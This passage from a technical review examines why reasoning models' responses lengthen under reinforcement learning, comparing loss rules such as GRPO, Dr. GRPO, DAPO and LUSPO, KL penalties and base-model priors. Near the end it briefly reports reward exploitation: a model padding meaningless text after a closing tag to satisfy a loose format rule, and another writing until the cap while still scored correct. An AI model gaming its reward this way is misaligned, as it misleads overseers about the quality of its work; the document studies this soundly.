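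According to their crossover-bias theory, an excess of short programs should also speed up bloat once selection starts to remove them. They tested this on a problem in which programs must determine whether an even number of four inputs are 1, with no size limit and with limits from 75 to 150 nodes. In roughly the first 10 to 15 generations, the most common program size was larger under the tighter limits. They suggest that this effect had probably gone unnoticed because researchers usually report average size rather than the most common size. They recommend adding a limit only later, for instance once average size passes a threshold.

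DeepScaleR's schedule was the opposite, with the tightest cap first, and its responses initially became shorter. This difference makes sense because a language model's training has no crossover to keep producing tiny responses for selection to remove, so the mechanism that Dignum and Poli describe has no obvious counterpart. Evolved programs also usually start well below the limit and grow towards it, whereas DeepScaleR's starting model already wrote responses to hard problems that were longer than its first cap.

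## Does length still grow once the loss is corrected?

The most direct way to measure the loss's effect on length is to train the same model on the same problems with two different losses, as several teams have done since early 2025. In most runs that started from a base model, responses still grew after the correction. The correction changed how much they grew, but did not always reduce the growth.

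### Three ways to average

Training code has to combine thousands of per-token terms into a single loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares three rules for doing this. GRPO averages within each response and then across responses, DAPO averages over all the tokens, and Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed maximum length. GRPO's rule favours long wrong answers and short correct ones, although it seems natural at first because developers care about whole answers rather than single tokens.

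DAPO's rule removes most, but not all, of this preference. It divides every token's loss by the group's total number of tokens, and each response supplies only part of that total. Suppose fifteen of sixteen responses have 1,000 tokens each. If the sixteenth has 4,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the total rises from 16,000 to 19,000, and the weight of each of its tokens falls by 16%. Under GRPO it would fall by 75%. Averaging over a whole batch of problems would shrink the remaining preference further.

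### GRPO and Dr. GRPO on the same problems

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, using questions from MATH, a set of about 12,000 high-school competition problems. A response earned 1 if it contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They used no format reward and no penalty for drifting from the original model, so the reward did not depend on length, apart from the cap.

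Mean response length rose with the training reward under both losses. When the reward gains slowed, GRPO's responses kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO limited further growth. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on five mathematics tests were also much shorter than GRPO's. Accuracy was similar, so this comparison of wrong answers is fairer than the one by Samineni and colleagues, whose models differed in how many problems they solved.

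Dividing the loss by length explains only part of the growth. Length still rose early on with the corrected loss, while the model was improving. This is roughly what one would expect if longer answers were at first more likely to be correct and the division then added further length.

The experiment leaves the size of each part somewhat uncertain. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives very hard problems less weight and could itself shorten wrong answers. A run that removed only the division by length would separate the two effects. Liu and colleagues show the lengths as curves, leave the training settings to their published code, and do not state how many random seeds they used.

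The prompt may also have contributed to the early growth. The team used the R1-Zero template, which suits Qwen models poorly. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved 61.8% of MATH500 with no template and only 21.2% with this one. Some of the early growth may therefore come from the model recovering its ability to write full solutions.

They repeated the comparison on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which started out much weaker at mathematics. Training with Dr. GRPO raised its average accuracy on the same five tests from 3.3% to only 6.8%. After further pre-training on mathematical web text, the same training raised it from 6.0% to 14.8%. When they also added question-and-answer pairs to the pre-training, accuracy went from almost zero to 20.7%.

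With GRPO, accuracy and length rose together on Llama, as they had for R1-Zero. Dr. GRPO reduced the growth in length, so Liu and colleagues suspect that much of it came from the loss. Without that comparison, an observer could easily conclude that mathematical pre-training had allowed long reasoning to emerge. Seeing this in a second model family makes it less likely that the first result was peculiar to Qwen.

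### Correct answers grew too

R1-Zero was trained with GRPO, and nobody has published a run of that size with the corrected loss. But we can still look for the effect of GRPO's division by length by comparing R1-Zero's correct and wrong answers, because the division should shorten correct answers and lengthen wrong ones. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero and measured the answers in characters.

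| | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Correct answers grew by almost exactly the same factor as wrong ones. If the division had acted separately on the two kinds of answer, wrong answers should have grown much more. However, R1-Zero solved most of the questions that V3-Base had failed, so its correct answers include harder problems that need more work. The division could also have taught the model, through its wrong answers, to write at greater length in general, which would lengthen its correct ones too. Given the table, the division is unlikely to be the whole cause of the growth, but it could still be a large part of it.

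Open-Reasoner-Zero also belongs with the uncorrected runs, because its PPO code divides by response length. Its answers seem to have stayed fairly short, since the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose only from 43.0% to 45.9% when Liu and colleagues raised the test limit from 3,000 to 8,000 tokens. The R1-Distill model of the same size rose from 28.5% to 54.7%, because the lower limit had cut off many of its answers.

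An uncorrected loss doesn't always produce much growth, either. In *R²PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with ordinary GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Correct answers averaged 212 tokens both after 100 steps and late in training, while wrong answers went from 281 to 295. They call this a "length explosion", which seems too strong. They measured only 100 test questions, and at about 81% accuracy, around 19 answers would have been wrong. A 14-token difference between such small groups could easily be chance.

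High accuracy may also explain why length changed so little. GRPO's division by response length lengthens wrong answers, so it affects mean length less when few answers are wrong. Longer answers also have little room to improve accuracy on grade-school problems.

### A correction that made responses longer

LUSPO, which multiplies each response's term in GSPO by the response's length, had the opposite effect from Dr. GRPO. Liu, Yin and colleagues compared it with GSPO by training two text models, the base model Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, on the DAPO-MATH-17K problems. The Qwen3 model is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and it had already been through extensive further training. Each step used 128 problems with eight responses per problem, and the cap was 32,768 tokens.

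| | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, mean length in tokens | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, AIME 2024 accuracy | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, mean length in tokens | 6,757 | 11,014 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, AIME 2024 accuracy | 76.7% | 83.6% |

The lengths are averages over validation problems. LUSPO's responses were 51% longer than GSPO's for the smaller model and 63% longer for the larger one. Length rose during training under both methods, but faster under LUSPO. On AIME 2025, the larger model's accuracy was 76.3% with LUSPO and 59.2% with GSPO, so at least some of the extra text was probably useful.

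The two corrections moved length in opposite directions because they removed different pressures. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, GRPO's division mainly lengthened wrong answers, whereas in GSPO the division probably did more to shorten correct ones. Correcting a loss removes one particular pressure on length, so responses can then get longer or shorter.

Faster learning may also explain part of the gap. Liu, Yin and colleagues compared the methods after the same number of steps, and LUSPO's training accuracy was higher throughout. If responses lengthen as a model learns to solve harder problems, the model that learns faster will have longer responses at any given step. Comparing lengths at equal accuracy would show how much of the gap remains. LUSPO also makes the loss thousands of times larger, but this is a less likely cause because AdamW, the optimizer the team used, rescales its steps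 and so largely cancels a uniform change in the loss.

The image results are more consistent with a direct effect of the loss. LUSPO kept response length stable on the image questions that made GSPO's response length collapse. When the team added the mathematics problems, LUSPO's responses were also longer than GSPO's throughout training. With either training set, LUSPO's average score on six visual reasoning tests was about two percentage points higher than GSPO's.

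LUSPO is not completely neutral to length. It keeps GSPO's ratio, which takes the $T$-th root of the change in a response's probability, where $T$ is the response's length. *ReSPO* (2026), crediting Shen and colleagues, points out that this makes the correction for reused rollouts depend on length. Suppose earlier updates have made a response 12 times as probable. An exact correction would multiply its weight by 12 whatever its length, but the root multiplies it by about 1.025 if the response has 100 tokens and 1.002 if it has 1,000. The problem doesn't arise at the first update on a batch, but LUSPO's runs made eight updates per batch. The reward in those runs also included a format bonus and the penalty for overlong responses.

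### Averaging over tokens

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, changed only the averaging rule in DAPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a cap of 2,048 tokens and Qwen3-1.7B with a cap of 8,192, each for 500 steps on two sets of mathematics problems, one with about 17,000 problems and the other with about 53,000.

They compared GRPO's per-response average, DAPO's token average, and a new rule that averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong responses. The new rule gives every token in a correct response one weight and every token in a wrong response another. As with training on only correct or only wrong responses, changing these two weights changes the size of the average first update on a problem but not its direction. The new rule is therefore also length-neutral before clipping takes effect, apart from small remnants like the one in DAPO's rule.

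The choice among the three rules made little difference to the best accuracy each run reached. Averaged over six tests, the best accuracies were always within 1.4 percentage points of one another. Differences at the end of training were somewhat larger, up to 3.4 points, and accuracy usually fell the most from its peak under the token average.

Huang and colleagues also plotted the loss itself for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and this curve contains information about length that they do not use. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the token-averaged loss at the first update on a batch is

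$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}|y_i|A_i=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(|y|,A)}{\overline{|y|}}$$

where $N$ is the total number of tokens in the group and $\overline{|y|}$ the mean length. The loss is thus a measure of within-problem covariance. If half the responses are correct with 1,000 tokens each and half are wrong with 1,400, the covariance is −200 and the loss is about +0.17.

In both runs, the token-averaged loss stayed well above zero, so wrong responses were longer than correct ones to the same problem, not just more common on problems that need long answers. The ratios differ slightly from 1 in later updates on a batch, but this should matter little for such a persistent pattern. The direct effect of selecting for correct answers should therefore have been to reduce the mean length in this model.

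The cap of 2,048 tokens probably produced some of this covariance, since responses that it cut off counted as both long and wrong.

Huang and colleagues instead interpret the positive loss as a sign that the token average gives too much weight to wrong responses. But longer responses also contribute more terms to the exact gradient, so a nonzero loss does not by itself favour any length. It may still affect stability, since large sums over long wrong responses can make individual updates noisier.

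### The run closest to neutral

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, removed more sources of length pressure than the other teams. They started from DAPO's settings and switched off its penalty for overlong responses. They also made only one update per batch of rollouts, so clipping had essentially no effect. They capped responses at about 16,000 tokens, a limit that fewer than 10% of responses exceeded at the start of training.

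Three models were trained on DAPO-Math-17k. Qwen3-4B-Base was trained for 320 steps, Qwen3-1.7B for 180 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for 480. For each model, the experiments compared a version without a length penalty to versions with penalties of various strengths.

Without a penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged more than 12,000 tokens on AIME 2024 after training. Base models rarely write that much before training, and the one Li and colleagues used, also with 4 billion parameters, averaged 950 tokens on their test. Even allowing for AIME's difficulty, most of the length very likely developed during training. The reward was neutral toward length, and the remaining effect of the division was probably about one-sixteenth as strong as GRPO's full preference. The cap could only have limited the length.

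This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that responses can grow much longer under a nearly neutral update. Not all of the growth was needed for accuracy. The unpenalized model solved 19.5% of AIME 2024, while the best penalized version solved 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens. The test has only 30 problems, so the accuracy gap is less certain than the difference in length. On Qwen3-1.7B, however, the unpenalized version matched or slightly outperformed the best penalized one.

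The longer responses still changed the model's answers. Nohara and colleagues sampled each problem many times and checked whether the most common answer was correct. It was correct more often as average length rose, even where the accuracy of individual samples had stopped improving or had fallen. Individual answers were more scattered, so a single response was less likely to match the most common one. The extra text is therefore unlike most inactive code in an evolved program, which experimenters can remove without changing the output.

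Accuracy rose and fell in the same way when they trained the distilled model on programming problems for 360 steps. However, these comparisons are between separately trained models, so they do not show whether one model's longer responses to the same problem were more or less accurate than its shorter ones, which is the relationship that selection acts on.

### Which pressures remain

A verbose model's responses can still get shorter when it is trained with the corrected loss. Mu and colleagues removed the length bias from GRPO and trained the small R1-Distill model under a cap of 8,192 tokens. Before training, limiting answers to that length lowered the model's AIME 2024 score by 9.6 percentage points. After training, the same limit lowered the score by less than 5 points, whether the model had trained on only wrong or only correct responses. Fewer of its correct answers needed more than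 8,192 tokens, which suggests that training had shortened them, probably because of the cap.

The table lists the runs with a corrected loss and the pressures that remained in each.

| Run | Reward | Loss | Cap in tokens | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Neutral | Clipping | Present | Rose with reward, then slowed |
| Dr. GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B | Neutral | Clipping | Present | Grew less than with GRPO |
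| LUSPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Format bonus, overlong penalty | Clipping, length-dependent ratio | 32,768 | Rose, reaching 3,940 |
| LUSPO, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Format bonus, overlong penalty | Clipping, length-dependent ratio | 32,768 | Rose, reaching 11,014 |
| LUSPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, image questions only | Format bonus, overlong penalty | Clipping, length-dependent ratio | 4,096 | Stable |
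| Token average, Qwen3-4B-Base | Neutral | Small remnant of division | About 16,000 | Over 12,000 on AIME 2024 |
| Bias-corrected GRPO, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Neutral | Clipping, only correct or only wrong responses | 8,192 | Probably fell |

Every run has a length cap, so none is free of all pressure on length. Only the Qwen3-4B-Base run combines a neutral reward with a nearly neutral loss and no effective clipping. The cap and the overlong penalty both discourage length, so neither can explain why responses grew. Clipping is harder to rule out because it can lengthen or shorten responses.

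Chance differences between runs may also be large. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports GRPO runs on MiniCPM, a small language model, with five random seeds for the data. Two of the five runs ended with answers averaging only 652 and 831 tokens, although the training cap was 10,240. A single pair of curves could therefore differ because of the seed rather than the loss. Liu, Yin and colleagues do not state how many seeds they used either, but they found longer responses with LUSPO on three models, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

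Of the runs in the table, the Dr. GRPO run on Qwen2.5-1.5B shows most clearly what happens to length after reward gains slow. Length growth slowed too, which is evidence against steady bloat under a corrected loss, at least over a run that long. A slower drift could still have gone unnoticed, because the token-averaged runs lasted only 180 to 500 steps, whereas Langdon followed his evolved programs for thousands of generations after they had reached the highest possible score.

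## What changes when training starts from human text

Genetic programming usually starts from random programs, which almost always perform poorly. In Langdon's runs, nothing later in the search pulled program sizes back towards those of the first random trees. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models starts from a base model that has learned from human text how worked solutions are written and where they end. The base model gives the end token some probability at every step, so it already defines a probability distribution over response lengths.

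Starting from human text changes what follows from Langdon's counting argument that long programs outnumber short ones of equal fitness. Long texts outnumber short ones too: with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each additional token multiplies the number of possible strings by 100,000. But the probabilities of all a model's responses can't add up to more than 1, so whatever probability the model gives to long responses is divided among all of them. Long strings therefore come to dominate only if training gives every correct string equal weight, however likely the base model was to write it.

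### Equal weight or base probability

Some training objectives do give equal weight. Suppose training maximizes reward plus an *entropy bonus*, which favours spreading probability over many responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(y)]+\beta H(\pi),\qquad H(\pi)=-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the bonus. Other objectives instead subtract a penalty for leaving the base model $\pi_0$:

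$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The *KL divergence* is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

One calculation solves both problems. Let $w(y)$ be 1 for the entropy bonus and $\pi_0(y)$ for the penalty. Either objective is then the average of $R(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/w(y))$. Now define

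$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{w(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Replacing $R(y)$ with $\beta\log(Z\pi^*(y)/w(y))$ turns the objective into $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. This is largest when the divergence is zero, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

With the entropy bonus, the optimum is proportional to $e^{R(y)/\beta}$, so all correct strings are equally likely. If the share of correct strings is about the same at every length, as in Langdon's account of programs, nearly all the probability goes to the longest strings allowed. Without a length limit, $Z$ is infinite and no optimum exists, because the model can always gain by writing more. Longer responses get a larger bonus because the entropy of a whole response is the expected sum of the entropies at its tokens. A bonus on the average entropy per token would not reward length directly.

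With the penalty, the optimal probability of a response $y$ is its base-model probability times $e^{R(y)/\beta}$, divided by $Z$. Correct responses become $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely relative to wrong ones, but the relative probabilities of any two correct responses stay the same as in the base model. Mean length therefore changes only if length and correctness are correlated among the base model's responses to the problem, as in the covariance formula for one step of selection. At $\beta=0.1$, $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 22,000, so unless correct responses are extremely rare, the optimum is close to the base model with its wrong responses removed.

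### A padding example

Suppose a model always answers a certain problem correctly but may put filler words, chosen from a set of ten, before the answer. The table compares two cases. In the first, every string of up to five fillers has equal weight. In the second, a base model adds another filler with probability 0.5 each time, with no limit.

| Fillers | Possible strings | Share with equal weights | Share under the base model |
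|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001% | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.01% | 25% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 9% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 90% | 1.6% |
| More than 5 | Not allowed | – | 1.6% |

With equal weights, 90% of responses have all five fillers and the mean is 4.9. The base model averages one filler. Each extra filler multiplies the number of strings by ten, but if the ten words are equally likely, it also makes each string twenty times less probable, so the total probability at each length is half that of the length before. Because every response is correct, the reward multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, and $Z$ cancels it. The mean therefore stays at one filler for any $\beta$, even without a cap.

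Padding becomes more common only if it makes correct answers more likely. For example, if the model were right 50% of the time without fillers and 60% of the time with at least one, removing all the wrong responses would raise the mean number of fillers from 1 to about 1.09.

### Training without the penalty

Many recent runs drop the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is useful when a neural network supplies the reward, because that network is reliable only on text similar to its training data. A fixed rule doesn't have this limitation, and dropping the penalty saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base without the KL penalty for up to about 700 steps, though with an explicit length penalty.

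Without the penalty, the objective is just expected reward, so in the padding example any number of fillers is equally good. The starting distribution can still persist. If each update multiplies the probabilities of all correct responses to a problem by the same factor, those responses keep their original proportions however long training lasts. GRPO also makes no update on a problem whose sampled responses are all correct.

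However, something else could change the length, such as sampling noise, clipping, division by response length, or a habit learned on other problems. No term in the objective would then reverse the change, so the base model would determine only the starting length.

A very small divergence penalty does little to limit drift. Raising the mean in the padding example from one filler to five produces a divergence of about 1.5. If the penalty applies to whole responses with a coefficient of 0.0001, this reduces the reward by only 0.00015. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used that coefficient for models of up to 14 billion parameters, so its runs could probably drift almost as much as runs without a penalty.

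### Learning parity from short and long answers

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, worked out what happens when the starting data contain a few long solutions among many short ones. In their main task, parity, the input is a row of $d$ bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. A short solution gives only the answer, while a long one gives the running product after each bit. For the bits +1, −1, −1, −1, the long solution is +1, −1, +1, −1. A fraction $p$ of the training examples have long solutions.

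They first trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next token in these examples. The models learned the long solutions quickly, because each running product depends only on the previous one and the next bit. They did not learn the short solutions for large $d$, because learning to predict the product in one step seems to require a number of examples that grows exponentially with $d$. Even a shallow transformer can compute parity in one step, so the models were not too small for the task.

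After this training, the models were *length-calibrated*, meaning they produced long responses with probability $p$, as in the data. The long responses were correct and the short ones were guesses that were right half the time, so accuracy was $p+(1-p)/2=(1+p)/2$.

The results were different with *greedy decoding*, where the model always chooses its most probable token. Greedy responses were long and correct when $p$ was above about $1/3$, but below that they were short and no better than chance, even after 50,000 steps with 256 new examples each.

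The threshold comes from the decision to stop. In a long solution, the first output is always the first bit. In a short one, it is the parity, which matches the first bit half the time. The first bit is therefore the most probable first output, with probability $(1+p)/2$. After that output, the probabilities of continuing and stopping are

$$P(\text{continue})=\frac{2p}{1+p},\qquad P(\text{stop})=\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

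Continuing is more probable only if $2p>1-p$, which means $p>1/3$.

### How selection makes the long form common

Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning. The simplest of their three algorithms, STaR, samples responses, discards the wrong ones, trains the model to predict the rest, and repeats. Among the correct responses, long ones have weight $p$ and short ones $(1-p)/2$. If the model stays length-calibrated and its short answers remain guesses, the share of long responses after one round is

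$$p'=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Each round doubles the odds of a long response, because long responses are correct twice as often as short ones. The table uses this formula with 50 bits and a starting share of 5%, and leaves out the end token.

| Round | Share of long responses | Mean length | Accuracy when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.050 | 3.5 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.095 | 5.7 | 54.8% |
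| 2 | 0.174 | 9.5 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.296 | 15.5 | 64.8% |
| 4 | 0.457 | 23.4 | 72.9% |

Greedy decoding switches from a short guess to a long, correct response in the fourth round, when the share passes one third. A graph of greedy responses would show a sudden jump, even though the odds had been doubling steadily.

Removing the base model's wrong responses would by itself raise the share of long responses only to 9.5%. Growth continues because the model can't learn which short answer belongs to which input, so its short answers are still guesses after each round. The optimum with a KL penalty therefore understates growth when the model has no practical way to reach that optimum. If short answers must remain guesses, the penalty allows the odds of a long response to rise by a factor of $e^{1/(2\beta)}$, which at $\beta=0.1$ takes the share from 5% to about 89%.

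The experiments matched this account. With 50 bits and a starting share of 25%, greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100% after a small amount of reinforcement learning, and response length rose from 1 to 50. This happened with STaR, GRPO and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. STaR, however, was unstable when the researchers sampled with high randomness and checked only the final answer. STaR and REINFORCE don't divide by response length, so the growth didn't require GRPO's division. None of the runs had a KL penalty.

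When GRPO began too early in the initial training, responses could get longer without the model learning the task.

Outputs grew only to the length of the long form in the data, but the transformers could process just $2d$ tokens, enough for the input bits and about as many output tokens. The experiment shows how a rare long form can become dominant, but it is a poor test of whether length would keep rising with a higher token limit.

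### Two theorems

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that both stages occur in a simpler model made of linear predictors, one for each output position and one for the decision to stop after the first output. Later predictors can use products of the latest output and each input bit, which a running product requires.

Their first theorem covers next-token training by stochastic gradient descent, with $p$ between 0 and 3/4. For a small error $\varepsilon$, the number of steps needed grows only polynomially in $d$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/p$. With high probability, the resulting model then

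- gives the long, correct response with probability $p$ and the short, correct one with probability $(1-p)/2$, each to within a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$
- under greedy decoding, writes a short guess if $p<1/3$ and the full correct solution otherwise.

The calibration comes from the training loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

The second theorem starts from such a model with $p<1/3$ and applies STaR with a reward that checks every step of the response. Each round raises the share of long responses from $p$ to about $2p/(1+p)$, with an error that can double every time. If the initial error is small enough, greedy decoding is fully correct after a number of rounds proportional to $\log((1-p)/p)$, where $p$ is the initial share. The formula doubles the odds of a long response each round, so the number of rounds needed is the smallest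 whole number above $\log_2((1-p)/p)-1$. An initial share of 5% takes 4 rounds, and 0.1% takes 9.

A behaviour that is very rare in the base model can therefore become dominant within a few rounds if it is much more successful than the alternative.

### The starting checkpoint can determine the final length

Tsilivis and colleagues also added a medium-length solution that skips every other running product. The inputs had 15 bits, and medium and long solutions each made up 10% of the data. The model learned the long solutions first and the medium ones later.

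They then ran REINFORCE from two checkpoints, rewarding only the correct answer. When it started after 5,000 steps of initial training, the model ended up writing almost only long responses, because only the long form was reliable at that point and selection favoured it over the medium form. After 50,000 steps, both forms were reliable, so selection did not favour either, and the model reached 100% accuracy with a mixture of the two.

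Training from the later checkpoint with an explicit length penalty in the reward produced a model that gave accurate, brief answers. The same training failed from the early checkpoint because the penalty discouraged long answers, the only kind the model could get right.

The reward, algorithm and data were the same for both checkpoints, so the difference in final length came from what each model could do at the start. The less experienced model ended up with longer responses, but a model that had learned the medium form didn't need much of the extra length.

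### Multiplication and school mathematics

Parity is unusual because a transformer can compute it without intermediate steps. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore trained a small transformer with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch to multiply numbers of four, five or seven digits. Each training set had 808,000 examples. Long solutions showed every step of grade-school multiplication, and short ones gave only the product.

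When long solutions were uncommon, greedy accuracy stayed near zero during the initial training. After a switch to GRPO with a 0-or-1 reward, accuracy and length rose rapidly if the model had already learned something from the long solutions. With seven digits and 10% long solutions, the model had not learned anything from them, and reinforcement learning failed with all three random seeds.

The threshold for greedy decoding was close to one half rather than one third. This makes sense because a short solution starts with a special marker and a long one with a digit, so the first token determines the form, and greedy decoding produces the more common one. Selection for long responses is also much stronger than for parity. A random guess at the product of two five-digit numbers is right about once in ten billion attempts, so nearly every correct response is long.

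One of these runs, which began from an early checkpoint with equal shares of long and short solutions, produced almost pure padding. The model learned to give the right answer but not to stop, and kept writing until it reached the maximum length. The reward still counted the answer as correct, while the separate evaluation program counted it as wrong. The model already had trouble stopping when the run began, and it kept this flaw because stopping earned no reward.

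The last experiments used pre-trained Llama models. Tsilivis and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on half of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, after removing the working from 95% of the solutions. They then trained it with GRPO on the other half, using 32 responses per question. Most of the reward was for a correct answer in the right place, with smaller amounts for using the required tags.

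At the first training step, most responses to a question about two people's ages contained no working. Many copied the prompt's placeholder, "reasoning process here", and then gave a guess. Only one of the 32 responses was correct, and its reasoning section read "could not solve the problem". After about 117 steps, most responses to another question showed the arithmetic and were correct, in a style similar to the remaining 5% of full solutions. Accuracy quickly matched that of a model trained on full solutions throughout.

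After that, accuracy and response length kept rising. By step 4,676, responses were much wordier and no longer resembled the solutions from the initial training. In one example, a two-sentence reference solution adds three song lengths and divides 40 by the total. The model's responses list the songs and their lengths, state the total, and restate the length of the journey before dividing.

Tsilivis and colleagues think the later growth draws on text from Llama's original pre-training. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. In the parity task, we know exactly what the longest form in the data is. Web text contains solutions of many lengths, along with repetition and long digressions, so it sets no obvious ceiling on output length. GRPO's division by length may also have affected this phase, and training had no KL penalty to limit drift.

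With the working removed from every GSM8K solution, only two checkpoints learned to solve the problems during reinforcement learning, and their responses did not get longer. With working in 1% of solutions, nearly all checkpoints improved and their responses got longer. The two whose responses stayed short levelled off at low accuracy.

On the harder MATH problems, Llama models already trained to follow instructions also tended to improve and write longer responses. Some of their responses didn't follow the format of the new training data, probably because Meta had trained these models on similar problems before release.

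### How base models differ

DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote "wait" and "Aha" before the training that produced R1-Zero, and it probably learned this from ordinary pre-training text. Liu and colleagues consider it nearly a pure base model because, without a prompt template, it was the least likely of the models they tested to answer a question rather than continue the text.

The starting point also depends on the prompt. Two runs from the same weights can start with very different responses if their prompts differ, because the prompt can greatly change a base model's accuracy, as it did for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

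Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models with the same basic recipe, using about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH for each. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no format reward. The loss averaged over all tokens, as in DAPO, and the response cap was 8,192 tokens. Length rose in nine of the ten models, which is broader evidence of growth under a nearly length-neutral loss than one or two models could give. But the changes differed greatly, as these five examples show.

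| Base model | Average accuracy before and after | Change in responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% / 29.2% | Grew from about 300 to over 1,200 tokens, with more checking and listing of cases |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% / 49.6% | Checking and backtracking rose from almost none to about half of responses |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3% / 55.2% | Grew slowly, with little change in reasoning habits |
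| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% / 59.5% | Length of finished responses hardly changed |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3% / 18.6% | Often reached the length limit with incoherent text in several languages |

Qwen-2.5-Math-7B improved by 22 percentage points without writing longer finished responses, so a large gain in accuracy does not require longer output. Zeng and colleagues suggest that its responses did not grow because its 4,000-token context was too small and the MATH problems were too easy for it. The comparison between model families is not fully controlled, because weaker models trained on easier problems and some used simpler prompts.

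The rise of checking in Mistral-Small-24B may look like a new ability only because the habit was at first too rare to show up in a few hundred samples. Under the doubling rule, a habit that rare could become common in about ten rounds. Zeng and colleagues argue that training did more than make existing answers more frequent. Even with up to 128 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 13 to 30 percentage points more problems than the base model on two competitions. More frequent common answers can't explain that gap, but training could still have spread a rare habit from problems where it already worked to problems where the base model almost never succeeded.

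In some model families, counting words such as "wait" may miss much of the change in reasoning habits. Words like "wait" and "recheck" stayed rare while DeepSeek-Math-7B was trained, but Zeng and colleagues, using GPT-4o as a judge, found a clear increase in checking and similar behaviour. The model often checked its work without using such words.

### Models that do not know when to stop

Base models often fail to stop after answering. Zeng and colleagues observed irrelevant or excessively long text early in training, so they tracked the share of responses that reached the length cap separately from the average length of those that ended normally. These two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose 20% of responses reach a cap of 8,192 tokens and the rest average 400, so the overall mean is 1,958. If training reduces the share reaching the cap to 5% while the average for the rest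 grows to 500, the overall mean falls to 885.

A drop in average response length early in a run may therefore only mean that the model is learning to stop. This could explain why wrong responses in the Countdown runs by Samineni and colleagues got shorter before getting much longer, though their results don't separate cut-off responses from finished ones. Distilled models whose responses shrink under a cap are a different case, because they start with long reasoning learned from another model.

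Rewards can also allow extra text after the answer. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter base model, reports that the model exploited a loose format rule by adding meaningless text after the final closing tag. The developers then required the end token immediately after that tag, which stopped the growth of trailing text. This rule removes padding that a check of the answer alone would allow, but it does not penalise long reasoning.

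The incoherent text from Mistral-7B-v0.1 may be an example of the counting argument in a language model. If training damages what a model learned from text, its next-token probabilities may become more even. In the extreme case, a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary would choose each token equally often, including the end token. Its responses would average 32,000 tokens without a cap, and about 77% of them would reach a cap of 8,192. Most would be long nonsense because only one token ends a response and all the others continue it. The real model was far from this extreme, since its accuracy improved overall, but it changed in the same direction.

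Mistral-7B also wrote much longer responses, with no gain in accuracy, when Zeng and colleagues trained it on problems that were too hard for it. Qwen-2.5-7B wrote shorter responses when they trained it on the easiest set. Mistral-Small-24B became unstable when they sampled only four responses per problem, and its responses quickly grew longer without a matching improvement. Length was much steadier with 32 responses per problem, which suggests that noisy updates can contribute to growth, perhaps by weakening the model's ability to stop.

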